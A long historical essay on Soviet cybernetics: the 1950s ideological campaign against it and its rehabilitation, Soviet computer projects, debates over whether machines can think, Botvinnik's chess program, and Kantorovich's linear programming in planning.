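Critics objected on philosophical grounds that cybernetics departed from dialectical materialism, the official Soviet philosophy, in two opposite directions. Dialectical materialism taught that everything is matter, but that life, thought and society are higher forms of matter with laws of their own. The critics called Wiener a "mechanist", someone who ignored those higher laws and explained a brain or a society as if it were a machine, because he compared the brain to a computer. They also called him an "idealist", someone who believed ideas could exist apart from matter, because he had written that "information is information, not matter or energy".

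Materialist argued that the two charges, mechanicism and idealism, were connected, although they seem incompatible. In this argument, someone who applies the principles of a calculating machine to all of nature and society, without regard for how these differ, ends up replacing the real world with an abstract scheme. Materialist called this "mechanicism turning into idealism". The argument raised a serious question about what kind of thing information is, on which philosophers still disagree, but people who had not seen the book could not pursue it.

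The critics did write about machines that take people's work, but they meant workers under capitalism. The dictionary entry accused cyberneticists of wanting to turn workers into an extension of the machine, and to replace thinking people, who fight for their interests, with machines in industry and war. *Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?* opens by attacking Western theorists who blamed technology for unemployment and war, and others who expected it to cure every social ill. Marxists were supposed to blame these problems on the owners of the machines.

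Gerovitch (2001), in *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War*, which is based on Moscow archives, found that the critics of cybernetics approved of using machines for calculation and automation but objected to comparing them with people. One critic denounced cybernetics as an American pseudoscience and, in the same article, called the computer a real scientific and technical achievement. Materialist thought computers had great value for building the economy, and Agapov looked forward to Soviet computers that would free people from the "dirty" mental labour of long calculations. Gerovitch's popular essay describes the campaign as an attack on the use of computers, but his archival findings do not support so strong a claim.

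### An order or a quota

In *Russian Scandals* (2001), Gerovitch argues that the campaign kept itself going, disputing historians' traditional assumption that Party or government agencies had planned it. Soviet journalists had to produce a steady supply of anti-American material, and each new critic took the previous one's accusations as established and added to them. The title refers to a parlour game in which players distort a story as they pass it along. Valery Shilov, whose *Reefs of Myths* (2014) deals with legends in the history of Soviet cybernetics, also doubts that anyone planned the campaign, according to Santos Junior's *Análise histórica sobre a evolução da cibernética na União Soviética (anos 1920-1970)* (2023). Santos Junior adds that Agapov and Yaroshevsky both admitted that they had known almost nothing about the subject.

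The archives contain general instructions to criticise foreign ideas. In March 1949 the Politburo ordered that the new *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* criticise "bourgeois trends in science and technology". In May 1952 the Academy's Institute of Philosophy promised to "criticize and destroy" reactionary trends that appeared abroad under fashionable new names. A writer with that assignment could choose cybernetics, which had a new name and came from America. In the case of genetics, documents show that Stalin personally edited the 1948 speech in which the agronomist Trofim Lysenko condemned the field. Peters knows of no direct evidence that Stalin took part in the campaign against cybernetics, but guesses that he disliked the field as he disliked other Western "pseudosciences". Yuri Zhdanov, who headed the Central Committee's science department at the time, later said that Stalin did not oppose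 cybernetics and supported the computer projects.

Крушанов, a philosopher, goes further and denies that Soviet philosophers persecuted cybernetics at all. He argues that after Stalin's death in March 1953 nobody was in a position to order a national campaign. He suspects that Fyodor Konstantinov, the new editor of *Problems of Philosophy*, printed Materialist's article to mark his arrival. The first argument does not apply to the years when Stalin was alive, and if Konstantinov did print the article for that reason, he was still a philosopher attacking cybernetics. But the guess about Konstantinov is consistent with Gerovitch's account, in which people published such articles because their jobs rewarded them for doing so.

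Krushanov also repeats a rumour about the dictionary entry. An anonymous source told another historian that Ekaterina Shkabara, a deputy to the designer of the first Soviet computer, had written it and suggested that her chief sign it. This third-hand account proves little, but it is more plausible than it sounds. Shkabara and a colleague, Lev Dashevskii, did publish denunciations of Wiener in which they praised their own research, as Kurek describes in *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union*. Computer builders had a good reason to do this, because if suspicion fell on cybernetics, their calculating machines were safe.

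### What the state was building

In January 1950, four months before Agapov's article, the government had issued a secret decree that started two rival projects for large electronic computers. The Academy of Sciences was to build the BESM ("large electronic calculating machine"), and the Ministry of Machine-Building and Instrument Construction was to build the Strela ("Arrow"). Sergei Lebedev was already building a smaller machine, the MESM, in Kiev with 12 designers and 15 technicians. They finished it in December 1951, and it was the first computer in continental Europe to run from instructions stored in its own memory.

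Lebedev faced indifference before he faced any ideological opposition. The president of the Ukrainian Academy, a biologist, saw little use for computers and gave him little help. Lebedev got funding when the military became interested. His sponsor, the mathematician Mikhail Lavrentyev, reportedly wrote to Stalin about the importance of computers for defence. The Soviet Academy's computer institute in Moscow had 60 people in 1948, and by April 1952 Lebedev's laboratory there alone had almost 150.

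Designers of nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and anti-missile defences used these machines. Moscow mathematicians travelled to Kiev in 1952 and 1953 to run their calculations on the MESM. The Ministry installed the first Strela in 1953 in the mathematical division that served the weapons programmes, and the Strela won the contest with the BESM the next year. The Ministry's factories made seven copies of the Strela. Georgii Grechko, later a cosmonaut, worked on the Academy's BESM in the mid-1950s and remembered that the nuclear scientists had it by day and the rocket designers by night. He said astronomy got "maybe five minutes" and the chemical industry half an hour.

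The computer specialists had to read Western work without appearing to agree with it. They kept what they called the objective content of a theory and denounced its philosophical interpretation in a preface. The mathematician Claude Shannon's paper on the theory of communication came out in Russian in 1953 as "The Statistical Theory of Electrical Signal Transmission". The editor called cybernetics the work of "philosophizing ignoramuses" but described Shannon's results as important. Thanks to prefaces like this, most Western books on computing reached Soviet readers within two years of publication, whereas Wiener's *Cybernetics* took ten.

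Researchers also avoided certain words, writing "storage" for a computer's memory and "data" for information. A colleague advised Lebedev against the phrase "logical operations", because logic was considered the philosophers' subject. One scientist explained that "storage" meant the same thing as "memory" but blocked Wiener's analogies. It's hard to tell how many of them believed what they wrote. In a secret report of 1952, Lebedev and the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh called comparisons between a computer and the brain "totally absurd". They may have been protecting the project, since officials read secret reports too, but many engineers in any country would have thought the same about the machines of 1952.

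### How the line changed

Anatolii Kitov, an army engineer, graduated from the artillery academy in 1950 with a gold medal. In 1952 the army sent him to the Ministry's computer bureau to look for military uses of computers, and he found Wiener's book in its secret library. He decided that cybernetics was a serious science and took the idea to his former teacher, the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov, who proposed that they write an article together. Kitov drafted it in the library. They approached Sergei Sobolev, the deputy director of the Institute of Atomic Energy, who had worked on the atomic bomb, to be the third author. Peters could not establish how much Sobolev wrote, but his name probably mattered more than his contribution to the text.

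Kitov and Lyapunov took the draft to *Problems of Philosophy*, and the editors agreed to print it if the Party gave permission. Officials in the Central Committee's science section then told them that the attitude to cybernetics had to change, but not all at once, and that they should give some public lectures first. They lectured through 1953 and 1954, while the same journal printed Materialist's article and the dictionary's editors prepared their entry. These officials evidently thought the Party had to be seen to give up its hostility to cybernetics gradually.

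Kitov also had support inside the army. According to the Computer Museum, he headed the artillery academy's computing department from 1952 and the Defence Ministry's Computer Centre No. 1 from 1954. In 1953 Admiral Aksel Berg, the deputy defence minister responsible for radar, asked him for a report on Western computing. Kitov wrote enthusiastically, and the ministry soon set up three computing centres with Strela machines.

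*Problems of Philosophy* published "The Main Features of Cybernetics" by Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov in August 1955. Flores (2022), in *Soviet Cybernetics*, treats Kitov as its main author. The three men defined cybernetics as combining the theory of information, the theory of high-speed electronic calculating machines and the theory of automatic control. Their central example was the computer, whereas Wiener had used automatic gun-aimers and similar devices. They compared brains and machines "from a functional point of view", meaning that the two might do the same job without being the same kind of thing.

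They also used the campaign's own tactics, writing that philosophers, misled by the noise about cybernetics abroad, had denied the value of a new science without understanding it. They suggested that Western reactionaries might have deliberately spread the mystical interpretation of cybernetics to mislead Soviet scientists and slow their work, which would make the critics dupes of America. They presented Wiener as a critic of capitalism who feared that robots would replace ordinary workers, and assured readers that automation under socialism would make work easier and more productive.

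"The Main Features of Cybernetics" (1955) quoted only one passage from Wiener. It included his statement that information is neither matter nor energy, which earlier critics had cited as proof of his idealism, and his next claim, that no materialism could survive today unless it allowed for this. Peters thinks the quotation tied cybernetics to the official philosophy. Gerovitch thinks the article made little use of philosophy and argued that cybernetics worked and must therefore be correct. He seems closer to right about why the argument succeeded. By 1955 the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device, and men who had done the calculations for such weapons had the standing to say what worked.

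The same issue carried a defence by Ernest Kolman, a Party philosopher with a long record of denouncing mathematicians for ideological errors. Kolman had already defended cybernetics in a lecture in November 1954. He reasoned that the capitalists would not be spending enormous sums on institutes, congresses and journals merely to discredit Pavlov, the physiologist whose theory of reflexes was Soviet orthodoxy, when there were cheaper kinds of propaganda. He also gave cybernetics respectable predecessors, including Pascal and a calculating-machine maker from St Petersburg. He had spent several years as a prisoner after departing from the Party line, and long afterwards he wrote that he had sincerely believed many wrong things, but it is still unclear why a man with his past took this side.

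### From suspect science to Party Programme

In 1959 the Academy of Sciences created a Council on Cybernetics under Berg to coordinate research and help found institutes. It began with eight sections, including mathematics, engineering, economics, biology, linguistics and a "special" one that was apparently military. By 1967 it had fifteen. In 1961 it started a series of volumes called *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*. That year's Party Congress adopted a new Programme that listed cybernetics among the sciences needed to build communism, and Khrushchev told the delegates to apply it widely, in planning, accounting, statistics and management as well as production. Journalists began to call computers "machines of communism".

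Researchers in other fields that had suffered under Stalin sought protection by calling their work cybernetics. Geneticists worked as "biological cyberneticists", and mathematical economists, whose subject had been nearly as suspect, practised "economic cybernetics". Kitov meanwhile proposed a national computer network for the economy, and the proposal soon ended his military career. By the early 1960s cybernetics covered so many things that the biologist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky used "a complete cybernetics" to mean a muddle, such as putting a letter in the wrong envelope.

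The supporters of cybernetics, who won the dispute, had more obvious professional interests in it than the critics did. Sobolev needed computing time, Kitov and Berg ran computing organisations, and the geneticists wanted their subject back. These interests don't make the supporters wrong.

### Whether the campaign delayed a computer

The Soviet Union was behind the United States in computing. Lebedev and Keldysh reported in 1952 that it had three large computers under construction, while the Americans had eleven in operation and ten more on the way. According to a secret report to the leadership, the United States had 2,319 computers of various types at the end of 1954, and the Soviet Union had ten.

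The ideologists are unlikely to have caused this gap, because the decree, the new institute building and the growth in staff all date from 1950 to 1952, when the attacks were beginning. Шпаковский (2023), in *Кибернетика в СССР*, also describes a leadership that worked hard to develop the field in those years. Neither Gerovitch nor Peters names a machine that anyone cancelled or postponed because of an article about cybernetics.

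Secrecy and the rivalry between the two computer projects did more identifiable harm. In 1949 Fedor Maiorov of the Moscow Mechanical Institute submitted the first Soviet textbook on electronic computers, based entirely on published sources. The censors blocked it for two years, and the Ministry then allowed it only as a classified publication. When the newspaper *Izvestiya* published an article on Soviet computing in 1951, Lavrentyev complained to the Central Committee that it made the country look ten years behind, and the Minister complained to the censors that it gave away state secrets. The Academy declassified the BESM in July 1954 and asked for permission to announce it, but the Ministry objected and the Party sided with the Ministry. One of the Academy's engineers said in 1955 that he and his colleagues knew more about foreign research than about the Ministry's. Gerovitch suspects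 that Ministry officials used secrecy to keep technical details from their competitors. Soviet delegates finally revealed the existence of their computers in October 1955, at a conference in West Germany.

The campaign probably did delay thinking about uses for computers beyond calculation. To avoid ideological attacks, specialists presented the machines as giant calculators and stayed away from biology, society and the economy. In 1954 Nikolai Matiukhin, who had led the construction of a small computer in Moscow, told a meeting that a socialist country should mechanise its planning as far as possible, but the first attempts came only in the late 1950s. Even here the ideologists may have made little difference, because the military had all the machines and economists would have had to wait for one anyway. In September 1955, after the journal had changed sides, the Academy set up a commission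 to allocate time on its two large computers. The commission recommended at least 20 percent for unclassified science, but the defence researchers who sat on it largely ignored this. That December Keldysh protested that his weapons mathematicians had received only 140 hours for the month, and demanded at least 50 a week.

### What the critics had to lose

The computers of 1950 threatened the jobs of people who did calculations for a living, but those people took no part in the campaign. The critics were journalists, philosophers and a psychologist, whose work no machine could do, and several of them were glad to let computers do arithmetic. If they were protecting anything, it was their standing. Philosophers had the power to rule on whether a science was acceptable, and a mathematical theory that covered machines, living things and society would compete with Marxist philosophy as an explanation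 of everything. The computer pioneer Boris Malinovsky later said that cybernetics was resented because it based its claims about society on mathematics instead of Marxism-Leninism.

This is plausible, but Malinovsky belonged to the other camp, and Gerovitch and Peters report no letter or minute in which a critic expresses such a fear. Agapov and Yaroshevsky had not read the book, so they could hardly have felt threatened by it. The philosopher Ilia Novik recalled that the critics attacked cybernetics with "indifference and even fatigue", which sounds as if they were carrying out an assignment. They also gave up easily. *Problems of Philosophy* reversed its position two years after it printed Materialist's article, and philosophers then found new work in cybernetics, writing about the nature of information. Berg's council had a philosophical section by 1962.

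Баранец and Веревкин (2018) argue that the ideological commitments of later historians have also distorted the story. The tale of brave scientists and ignorant philosophers suited the cyberneticists, and Крушанов, who defends the philosophers, is a philosopher himself. A modest version of the doctrine explanation is still the best supported. The critics objected to cybernetics in the terms of their philosophy, kept doing so while it was expected of them, and stopped when the Party's attitude changed. But doctrine restricted what people could say about computers far more than it restricted building them.

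Scientists did defend their own fields against cybernetics later, once it had become a rival with its own posts and institutes. Until Lysenko's fall in 1964, he and his allies fought Lyapunov's attempt to treat genetics as a study of coded information. At a Moscow conference in May 1962, followers of Pavlov traded bitter accusations with physiologists who compared the brain to a computer. The Pavlovians called the comparison mechanistic, though Pavlov himself had compared the nervous system to a telephone switchboard.

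## Soviet intellectuals on whether machines can think

After the Party accepted cybernetics, Soviet scientists could publicly ask whether a computer might think. In 1961 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov told a Moscow audience that people could in principle build a thinking machine. Most Soviet scientists and philosophers who wrote on the subject preferred to call the computer a tool, and the philosopher Evald Ilyenkov argued that only a person living among other people can think. Meanwhile Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world chess champion, was trying to make a computer choose chess moves the way he did.

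### Physicists and lyricists

A quarrel between writers and engineers preceded the Soviet debate on whether machines can think. In September 1959 *Komsomolskaya Pravda*, the newspaper of the Communist youth league, printed a reply by the novelist Ilya Ehrenburg to a letter from a student called Nina. She had fallen out with an engineer, Yuri, who thought art no longer mattered in the atomic age. Ehrenburg answered that people had to educate their feelings as well as their minds. In October the paper printed a defence of Yuri by Igor Poletaev, an engineer who had recently written a popular book on cybernetics. Poletaev said his contemporaries lived by reason and had no time to sigh over Bach or the poet Alexander Blok.

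That month the poet Boris Slutsky gave the dispute its name with "Physicists and Lyricists", a short poem in the *Literary Gazette*. He wrote that physicists were held in esteem and lyric poets were not, partly because of the poets' own sugary verses, and he claimed to find this more interesting than hurtful.

Ehrenburg thought that a country of engineers might neglect its feelings, and Slutsky thought that the greatness people used to find in verse had moved to science. Neither side was arguing about a machine that could write poems. Writers stood to lose prestige more than income, since state publishers paid them at set rates regardless of what young engineers thought of Blok. *Komsomolskaya Pravda*'s editors chose which readers' letters to print, so the letters are a poor guide to how many people agreed with Poletaev.

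### Kolmogorov's argument

Kolmogorov belonged to both camps. He had set out the modern foundations of probability theory in 1933, and in the early 1960s he was using statistics to study the rhythm of Mayakovsky's verse. On 6 April 1961 he gave a lecture at Moscow University called "Automata and Life", which he had intended for the mathematics faculty but which turned into a public event. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, he began by asking whether machines can reproduce and evolve into better machines, whether they can feel emotions, and whether they can have desires and set themselves problems that their builders never gave them. He told the audience that a materialist has no fundamental reason to answer no.

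Kolmogorov summarised his reasoning later that year in a letter to Aksel Berg, the admiral who headed the Academy's Council on Cybernetics. Friedrich Engels had defined life as the way protein bodies exist. Kolmogorov thought this was correct as long as scientists knew only the life on Earth. But space travel had made it possible to meet living and even thinking beings made of something else (Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth six days after the lecture). He argued that scientists therefore needed to define life and thought by what a system does, whatever its material. For example, he suggested that people should accept a system as thinking if they could intelligently discuss the problems of modern science or literature with it.

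Kolmogorov answered the objection that a computer only does arithmetic, one step at a time, by arguing that a system with a very large number of parts can gain qualitatively new properties even if each part only does arithmetic. Marxist readers would have recognised the principle, because their philosophy taught that enough change in quantity produces a change in quality. Kolmogorov concluded that anyone who defines life and thought by function must admit that people could, in principle, create living and thinking beings artificially.

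He expected much less of the machines of 1961. *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* (Kirtchik, 2023) quotes him as saying "In practice, I am a big sceptic", although he added that it was wrong to use a machine's lack of dialectics as an excuse. He complained that researchers studied the simplest reflexes and formal logic and ignored everything between them. He also thought that popular writers who described machines composing music oversimplified human creativity. In his view, engineers could not build a machine that wrote interesting music until they understood how a being that needs music differs from one that doesn't.

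The lecture made people nervous. Tondl (1963) reported both great sympathy and very strong criticism in the Czech paper *K diskusi o perspektivách kybernetiky*. A popular magazine, *Technology for Youth*, was preparing to publish an account of the lecture written by Kolmogorov's colleague N. G. Rychkova, and Berg sent Kolmogorov an inquiry. Kolmogorov answered that the unease came from his own ideas and not from Rychkova's text, which contained nothing "criminal". He added that the editors would listen if Mstislav Keldysh, then president of the Academy, found publication quite inadmissible. Keldysh had dismissed comparisons between computers and brains in 1952, but he evidently let the account pass, because the magazine printed it in October and November 1961.

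Kolmogorov also sent a copy of the letter to the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov, Berg's deputy, with a note saying he had begun to doubt whether it was wise to include his fourth point, about the modest achievements of cybernetics, in a reply to Berg. So at least part of his worry was that he had offended the supporters of cybernetics by saying that they exaggerated.

The argument depends mostly on defining thinking by function. If a thinking system is one that can hold an intelligent conversation, and people are material systems that do this, it is hard to see why no other material system ever could. Language models can now discuss science and literature, so they pass the test Kolmogorov gave as an example. Anyone who still denies that they think has to explain what the test leaves out.

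### A tool, never a thinker

In 1962 Berg wrote that machines "do not think and never will", because only the living nerve cells of a human brain can think. He was defining thought by its material, as Engels had defined life, and he gave no reason why nerve cells should matter. Berg's and Kolmogorov's views nonetheless appeared together in *The Possible and the Impossible in Cybernetics* (1963), which Berg edited with the philosopher Ernest Kolman. The book began with Kolmogorov's theses and ended with an article by Berg.

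The prevailing view, closer to Berg's, was that a computer could assist and extend human thought but could not be a thinking subject. Kirtchik finds that both enthusiasts for cybernetics and its critics helped form this consensus, and that Soviet authors justified it in two ways. They distinguished creative work from mechanical work such as calculation, and held that a computer could only rearrange existing patterns. They also held that human thinking is a product of society, built up over countless generations, so an engineer could not find it in the brain and copy it.

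Later events count against the claim about creativity. In 1996 a program at the Argonne National Laboratory in the United States proved Robbins's conjecture, a statement in algebra that had been unproved since the 1930s. Crediting the programmers instead would imply that a pupil's discoveries belong to his teachers. Germogen Pospelov, the retired air force general who led Soviet work on artificial intelligence, had similarly credited programmers in 1985, when he called a chess tournament with a computer a tournament between programmers.

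Anatoly Dneprov, an engineer who wrote science fiction, defended the consensus in his 1961 story "The Game". In it, 1,400 young mathematicians sit in a stadium and pass zeros and ones to one another by fixed rules for several hours. The organiser then tells them that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. None of them knew they were translating, so he concludes that a machine cannot think either, however well it imitates thought. The American philosopher John Searle published almost the same argument in 1980, using one man in a room with a book of rules for Chinese.

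Dneprov showed that no single mathematician understood the sentence. A single nerve cell doesn't understand anything either, and Kolmogorov had claimed only that a whole system could have properties its parts lack. Searle answered this kind of reply by saying that the man could learn the rule book by heart and still not understand Chinese. The two sides have never settled this, because they disagree about whether understanding is more than the ability to do what a person who understands can do. Dneprov's stadium also translated only one short phrase, far less than the conversation Kolmogorov had in mind.

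The consensus did not stop people from building machines. CIA analysts concluded that Marxist dogma was not holding back Soviet research on artificial intelligence, and considered the debate a rare example of intellectual freedom in the Soviet Union. Another CIA report warned that the research could greatly strengthen a centralised state if it improved economic decisions. There were also dissenters within the Soviet bloc. In Hungary, *A gépi gondolkodás lehetőségének tagadásával kapcsolatos szemléleti korlátokról* (Gáspár, 1976) examined the mistakes in philosophers' arguments against thinking machines.

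The consensus influenced what Soviet researchers counted as artificial intelligence. Dmitry Pospelov, a mathematician and no relation of the general, wanted computers to help people manage large systems such as oil fields, where experts rely on knowledge that nobody has fully put into formulas. His teams therefore needed psychologists and practitioners as well as programmers. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who later became famous for their theory of how machines learn from data, were not members of the Academy's bodies on artificial intelligence. People in their field continued their research under other labels, such as "adaptive systems".

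In 1986 Germogen Pospelov told the Academy that artificial intelligence in the literal sense did not exist and never would. Around the same time, he was asking it to set up a council on the subject. He estimated that 250 people in the country worked in the field, compared with probably several thousand in the United States. He linked the field's weakness to the growing Soviet lag in computers and software, which fits the technical explanation better than the doctrinal one. The Academy set up the council in 1987.

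### Ilyenkov's objection

According to Chukhrov's *The philosophical disability of reason* (2020), Ilyenkov considered the brain a secondary organ of thought. Like the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, he believed that a child learns to think by taking part in what other people do, using tools and words that earlier generations made. On this view, an engineer who copied the brain, or the rules of logic, would leave out the social activity that thinking depends on. In a 1966 article with two co-authors, Ilyenkov wrote that the problem of man and machine was really about the relations between people who live and work by means of machines, and that Western specialists had misunderstood it.

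He concluded that to make an artificial mind, engineers would have to build a whole civilisation of machines that could live independently of people. He also argued that a machine has to remove a contradiction before it can continue, whereas a person can hold on to the contradiction and learn from it.

His satire "The Mystery of the Black Box" (1968) is about a cyberneticist called Adam Adamich, who builds machines that improve themselves. One of them, a thinking ear, eventually hears every sound on the planet. It has nothing left to hear, but its program still requires it to improve. The machines set up a Black Box to swallow such contradictions. In the end they cut off Adam Adamich's head for thinking too much and replace it with a memory device.

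Ilyenkov pointed to a school for deaf-blind children in Zagorsk, near Moscow, as evidence. One of its pupils, Alexander Suvorov, later graduated from Moscow University. When a student asked him how his mind had developed without sight or hearing, Suvorov replied that he saw and heard with the eyes and ears of his friends and of all humanity.

This is good evidence that other people can make up for missing senses, but poor evidence that the brain is secondary, since Suvorov had a working one. He had also lost his sight at about three and his hearing at about nine, after he had learned to speak. David Dubrovsky attacked Ilyenkov's theory in *Problems of Philosophy* in 1968 and defended the role of the brain. He is hardly neutral, and in *To the 50th anniversary of debates with E.V. Ilyenkov on the problem of the ideal* (2023) he still writes of "falsifications" connected with the Zagorsk experiment.

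The larger weakness in Ilyenkov's argument is that it infers what could ever think from how people come to think. A child joins the existing civilisation rather than needing a separate one, and Ilyenkov gave no convincing reason why a machine could not do the same. Yuri Lotman, the leading Soviet theorist of signs and culture, also believed that intelligence was social, but he drew a more hopeful conclusion. In 1977 he proposed that a theory of artificial intelligence should start from culture, the collective mind, rather than the individual mind. Engineers who train language models on the writings of millions of people are doing something close to this, though they didn't get the idea from Lotman.

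Ilyenkov's argument is stronger when he discusses activity. A program that answers questions about hunger has never been hungry, and it isn't obvious that reading about a need can replace having one. Kolmogorov had raised the same difficulty with his example of music, but he treated it as a problem for future engineers, while Ilyenkov thought engineering could not solve it.

### Botvinnik's chess program

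Botvinnik, world chess champion for most of the years from 1948 to 1963, was also an electrical engineer. In the 1960s he began to write down how a master chooses a move, so that a computer could do it. A chess position usually offers about 35 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side produces about 1.8 billion sequences. A program can skip those that could not affect its choice, which cuts the number to fewer than 100,000 at best, but a master considers only a handful.

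In a book published in 1968, Botvinnik described the master's game as a control system with three levels. At the lowest level, a single piece travels towards a target. At the next, a small group of pieces helps or hinders it, and at the top the player weighs all these local fights across the board. His program, Pioneer, was supposed to examine only moves that served a purpose in one of these fights. He had government support and a group of mathematicians to write it, but it never became a complete, competitive player. Botvinnik gave up on it only a few years before he died in 1995.

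The Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow had a rival program, Kaissa, which relied on searching large numbers of moves. Kaissa won the first World Computer Chess Championship in August 1974, according to a France 24 report reprinted in Your Democracy's *AI vs искусственный интеллект*. Kirtchik found that members of the Academy's programme on artificial intelligence often refused to count such programs as part of their field, because the programs did not imitate human players. Botvinnik's project came closer to their idea of an intelligent machine, though it could not play a proper game. Kaissa's approach later proved more successful, and IBM's Deep Blue, which relied mainly on search, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

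In 1979 Botvinnik proposed using Pioneer to plan repairs of power-station equipment. Engineers have to shut down each generator for maintenance while the others meet demand for electricity. If ten generators can each go out of service in any of twelve months, there are almost 62 billion possible schedules. A method that picked out the few worth considering would save a great deal of work. Kirtchik records the proposal but mentions no power station that followed Pioneer's schedules. Botvinnik later suggested using the program to plan the national economy for periods of fifteen and twenty-five years.

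The method suited repair schedules far better than it suited the whole economy. In chess, the computer has complete information about where every piece is and how it can move. An engineer planning repairs knows how many generators there are and roughly how long each job takes, but a national planner had to rely on the factories' own cautious figures.

### Whose work was at stake

Kolmogorov and Botvinnik both argued for machines that might one day do what they did best. Kolmogorov told his audience to be proud that humans could create such complex and beautiful things, and he assured Berg that explaining human creativity could not reduce its value. Neither man risked much by this. Kolmogorov expected thinking machines to take a long time, and Botvinnik had lost his title for good in 1963 and gave up competitive chess in 1970. Still, their support for such machines doesn't fit the job-protection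 explanation.

Ilyenkov comes closest to what it predicts. He believed that philosophy was the science of thinking, so a successful science of thinking machines would have taken over his subject. Chukhrov describes Ilyenkov's anxiety that computation would displace philosophy, and notes that by 1978 former physicists and engineers held many of the leading posts in Soviet philosophy. In 1974 Boris Ukraintsev, an engineer by training, became director of the Institute of Philosophy, where Ilyenkov worked, and set up a section on the philosophical problems of cybernetics. Ilyenkov mocked him in print under a thinly disguised name. Ilyenkov had also drafted a letter to the Party's Central Committee, probably in 1967, complaining that formal logic and cybernetics were pushing out dialectics. It is not clear whether he sent it.

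These complaints are direct evidence that he cared about the standing of his discipline. But he had already defined philosophy as the science of thinking in 1954, when cybernetics was still in disgrace, and the university removed him from teaching the next year. If he had only wanted to protect his position, he would have dropped the idea. He also accepted computers as an indispensable aid to thought, and he had some reason to be irritated by the fashion for cybernetics. Gerovitch (2002) concludes in *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* that cybernetics had become a shallow trend by the end of the 1960s.

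Berg's motives are harder to judge, because his inquiry to Kolmogorov does not survive in print. His position suggests a possible motive, though this is a guess. He headed the council that shared in the prestige of cybernetics, and talk of machines replacing the human mind could have revived the accusations of the early 1950s. Psychologists benefited more visibly from the distinction between creative and mechanical work. *Rules of creative thinking* describes how they persuaded themselves that automation required a workforce able to think creatively and, in the 1960s and 1970s, worked to define, measure and teach that ability.

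## Economists and optimal planning, from Kantorovich to SOFE

Soviet economists had to decide what to do with a mathematical method that already worked, while philosophers disputed what machines might one day do. Leonid Kantorovich published linear programming in 1939. He soon came to believe that the calculation used to assign work to a plywood factory's machines could also determine what the country should produce and what prices it should set. Gosplan drew up the national plan, and prices were explained by the political economists, academics who guarded Marxist economic doctrine and argued mainly in words.

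### A booklet that avoided the word "economic"

The plywood trust had asked which of its veneer-cutting machines should cut which kinds of wood. Leningrad University printed a thousand copies of a booklet containing Kantorovich's general solution to such problems. According to Polterovich's *Mathematical Economics in the Era of Socialism, and Transition to the Market* (2024), people from industry approved the booklet at a meeting, and the university sent it to fifty people's commissariats, as ministries were then called.

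Academic audiences gave Kantorovich more trouble. When he lectured at Leningrad's Polytechnic Institute and House of Scientists, listeners objected that mathematical economics in the West was an anti-Marxist school that defended capitalism. He therefore avoided the word "economic" where he could and wrote about the organisation and planning of production. He explained what the shadow prices meant only in an out-of-the-way part of the second appendix, in what he called half-Aesopian language, wording that looks innocent to a censor but has a further meaning for informed readers.

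He had reason to be careful. In the 1920s the Soviet Union had mathematical economists of international standing, many of them at Nikolai Kondratiev's Conjuncture Institute in Moscow. They favoured a mixture of plan and market, and the government closed the institute in 1928. The police arrested Kondratiev in 1930 and shot him in 1938. Grigory Feldman, a Gosplan engineer, published one of the first mathematical models of economic growth in 1928. He had to leave Gosplan in 1931 and was sent to a labour camp in 1937. Viktor Novozhilov, a Leningrad economist who later became Kantorovich's ally, published nothing between 1929 and 1939, and Polterovich thinks this saved him. Ellman (2022), in *Leonid Kantorovich*, notes that an accusation of "anti-Marxist bourgeois views" could be fatal in 1939.

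### Gosplan's refusals

In September 1942 Kantorovich finished a longer and less mathematical account of how to apply his method to the whole economy. His friend Sergei Sobolev, a mathematician who later put his name to a defence of cybernetics, sent it to Gosplan. At a meeting there in 1943 the statistician Boris Yastremsky remarked that "the fascist Pareto" also talked about an optimum. Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist, had defined an optimum as a state in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. He died in 1923, a few months after Mussolini came to power. The story comes from Kantorovich, who added that his listeners would know how such a remark sounded in 1943.

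Kantorovich asked again in 1944. Vladimir Starovsky, the head of TsSU, then part of Gosplan, replied that Gosplan could not put the proposals to practical use. He said Gosplan had sent them to the Academy of Sciences, which could decide whether they had any theoretical value. People around Kantorovich told him it was dangerous to go on, so he stopped, and was depressed for a time.

Historians can't reconstruct what Gosplan's officials thought because too few of the papers are open. Iosif Romanovsky, Kantorovich's colleague and son-in-law, summed up their answer as "you do your job, we do ours". If they said it, they were guarding their own work, but this is a story from Kantorovich's family about the officials who turned him down. The officials also had more ordinary reasons to reject a professor's plan for replacing their methods, since they were running a war economy in a country without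 a single electronic computer.

The economist Yaroshenko had proposed that political economy should deal with the rational organisation of production and planning, for which linear programming would have been a suitable tool. Stalin ruled in 1952 that these were questions of policy, which the leadership would decide without economists. The political economists' job was therefore to explain and justify plans that other people had made, so they were not defending any share in making them.

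Using mathematics in economics could still get scholars into trouble. In 1949 the Moscow Institute of Transport Engineers dismissed Aleksandr Lurie, an economist who used mathematics to study transport, for trying to smuggle "capitalist methods of calculation" into a socialist economy. He then earned his living as a private tutor for several years. Kantorovich, who won a Stalin Prize, was safer because he was calculating explosions for the atomic bomb project.

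He tried Gosplan again, through an intermediary, soon after Stalin's death. In July 1954 Sergei Vallander, a vice-rector of Leningrad University, wrote to the head of the government, Georgy Malenkov, that Kantorovich's methods would raise the country's output by at least 50 to 70 percent. The figure was a guess, because nobody had tried the methods on anything near that scale. Malenkov's office passed the letter to Gosplan and TsSU, and Starovsky answered it together with Gennady Sorokin of Gosplan.

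Kantorovich's critics objected that his prices clashed with the labour theory of value and that his way of judging investments resembled the capitalist rate of profit. They also thought that a calculation for the whole country would need far more information and computing power than anybody had. But they accepted the method for planning transport and cutting materials, as long as provinces, industries and local bodies used it and the national planners did not.

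The computing objection was sound in 1954, when the country had hardly any computers. The doctrinal objection doesn't explain why Sorokin and Starovsky drew the line between small problems and the national plan. If shadow prices contradicted Marx, they did so in a railway depot as much as in Gosplan. Computing limits would explain the line, because people could solve small problems by hand, but so would a wish to keep outsiders away from the national plan.

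### The labour theory of value and the price of a mine

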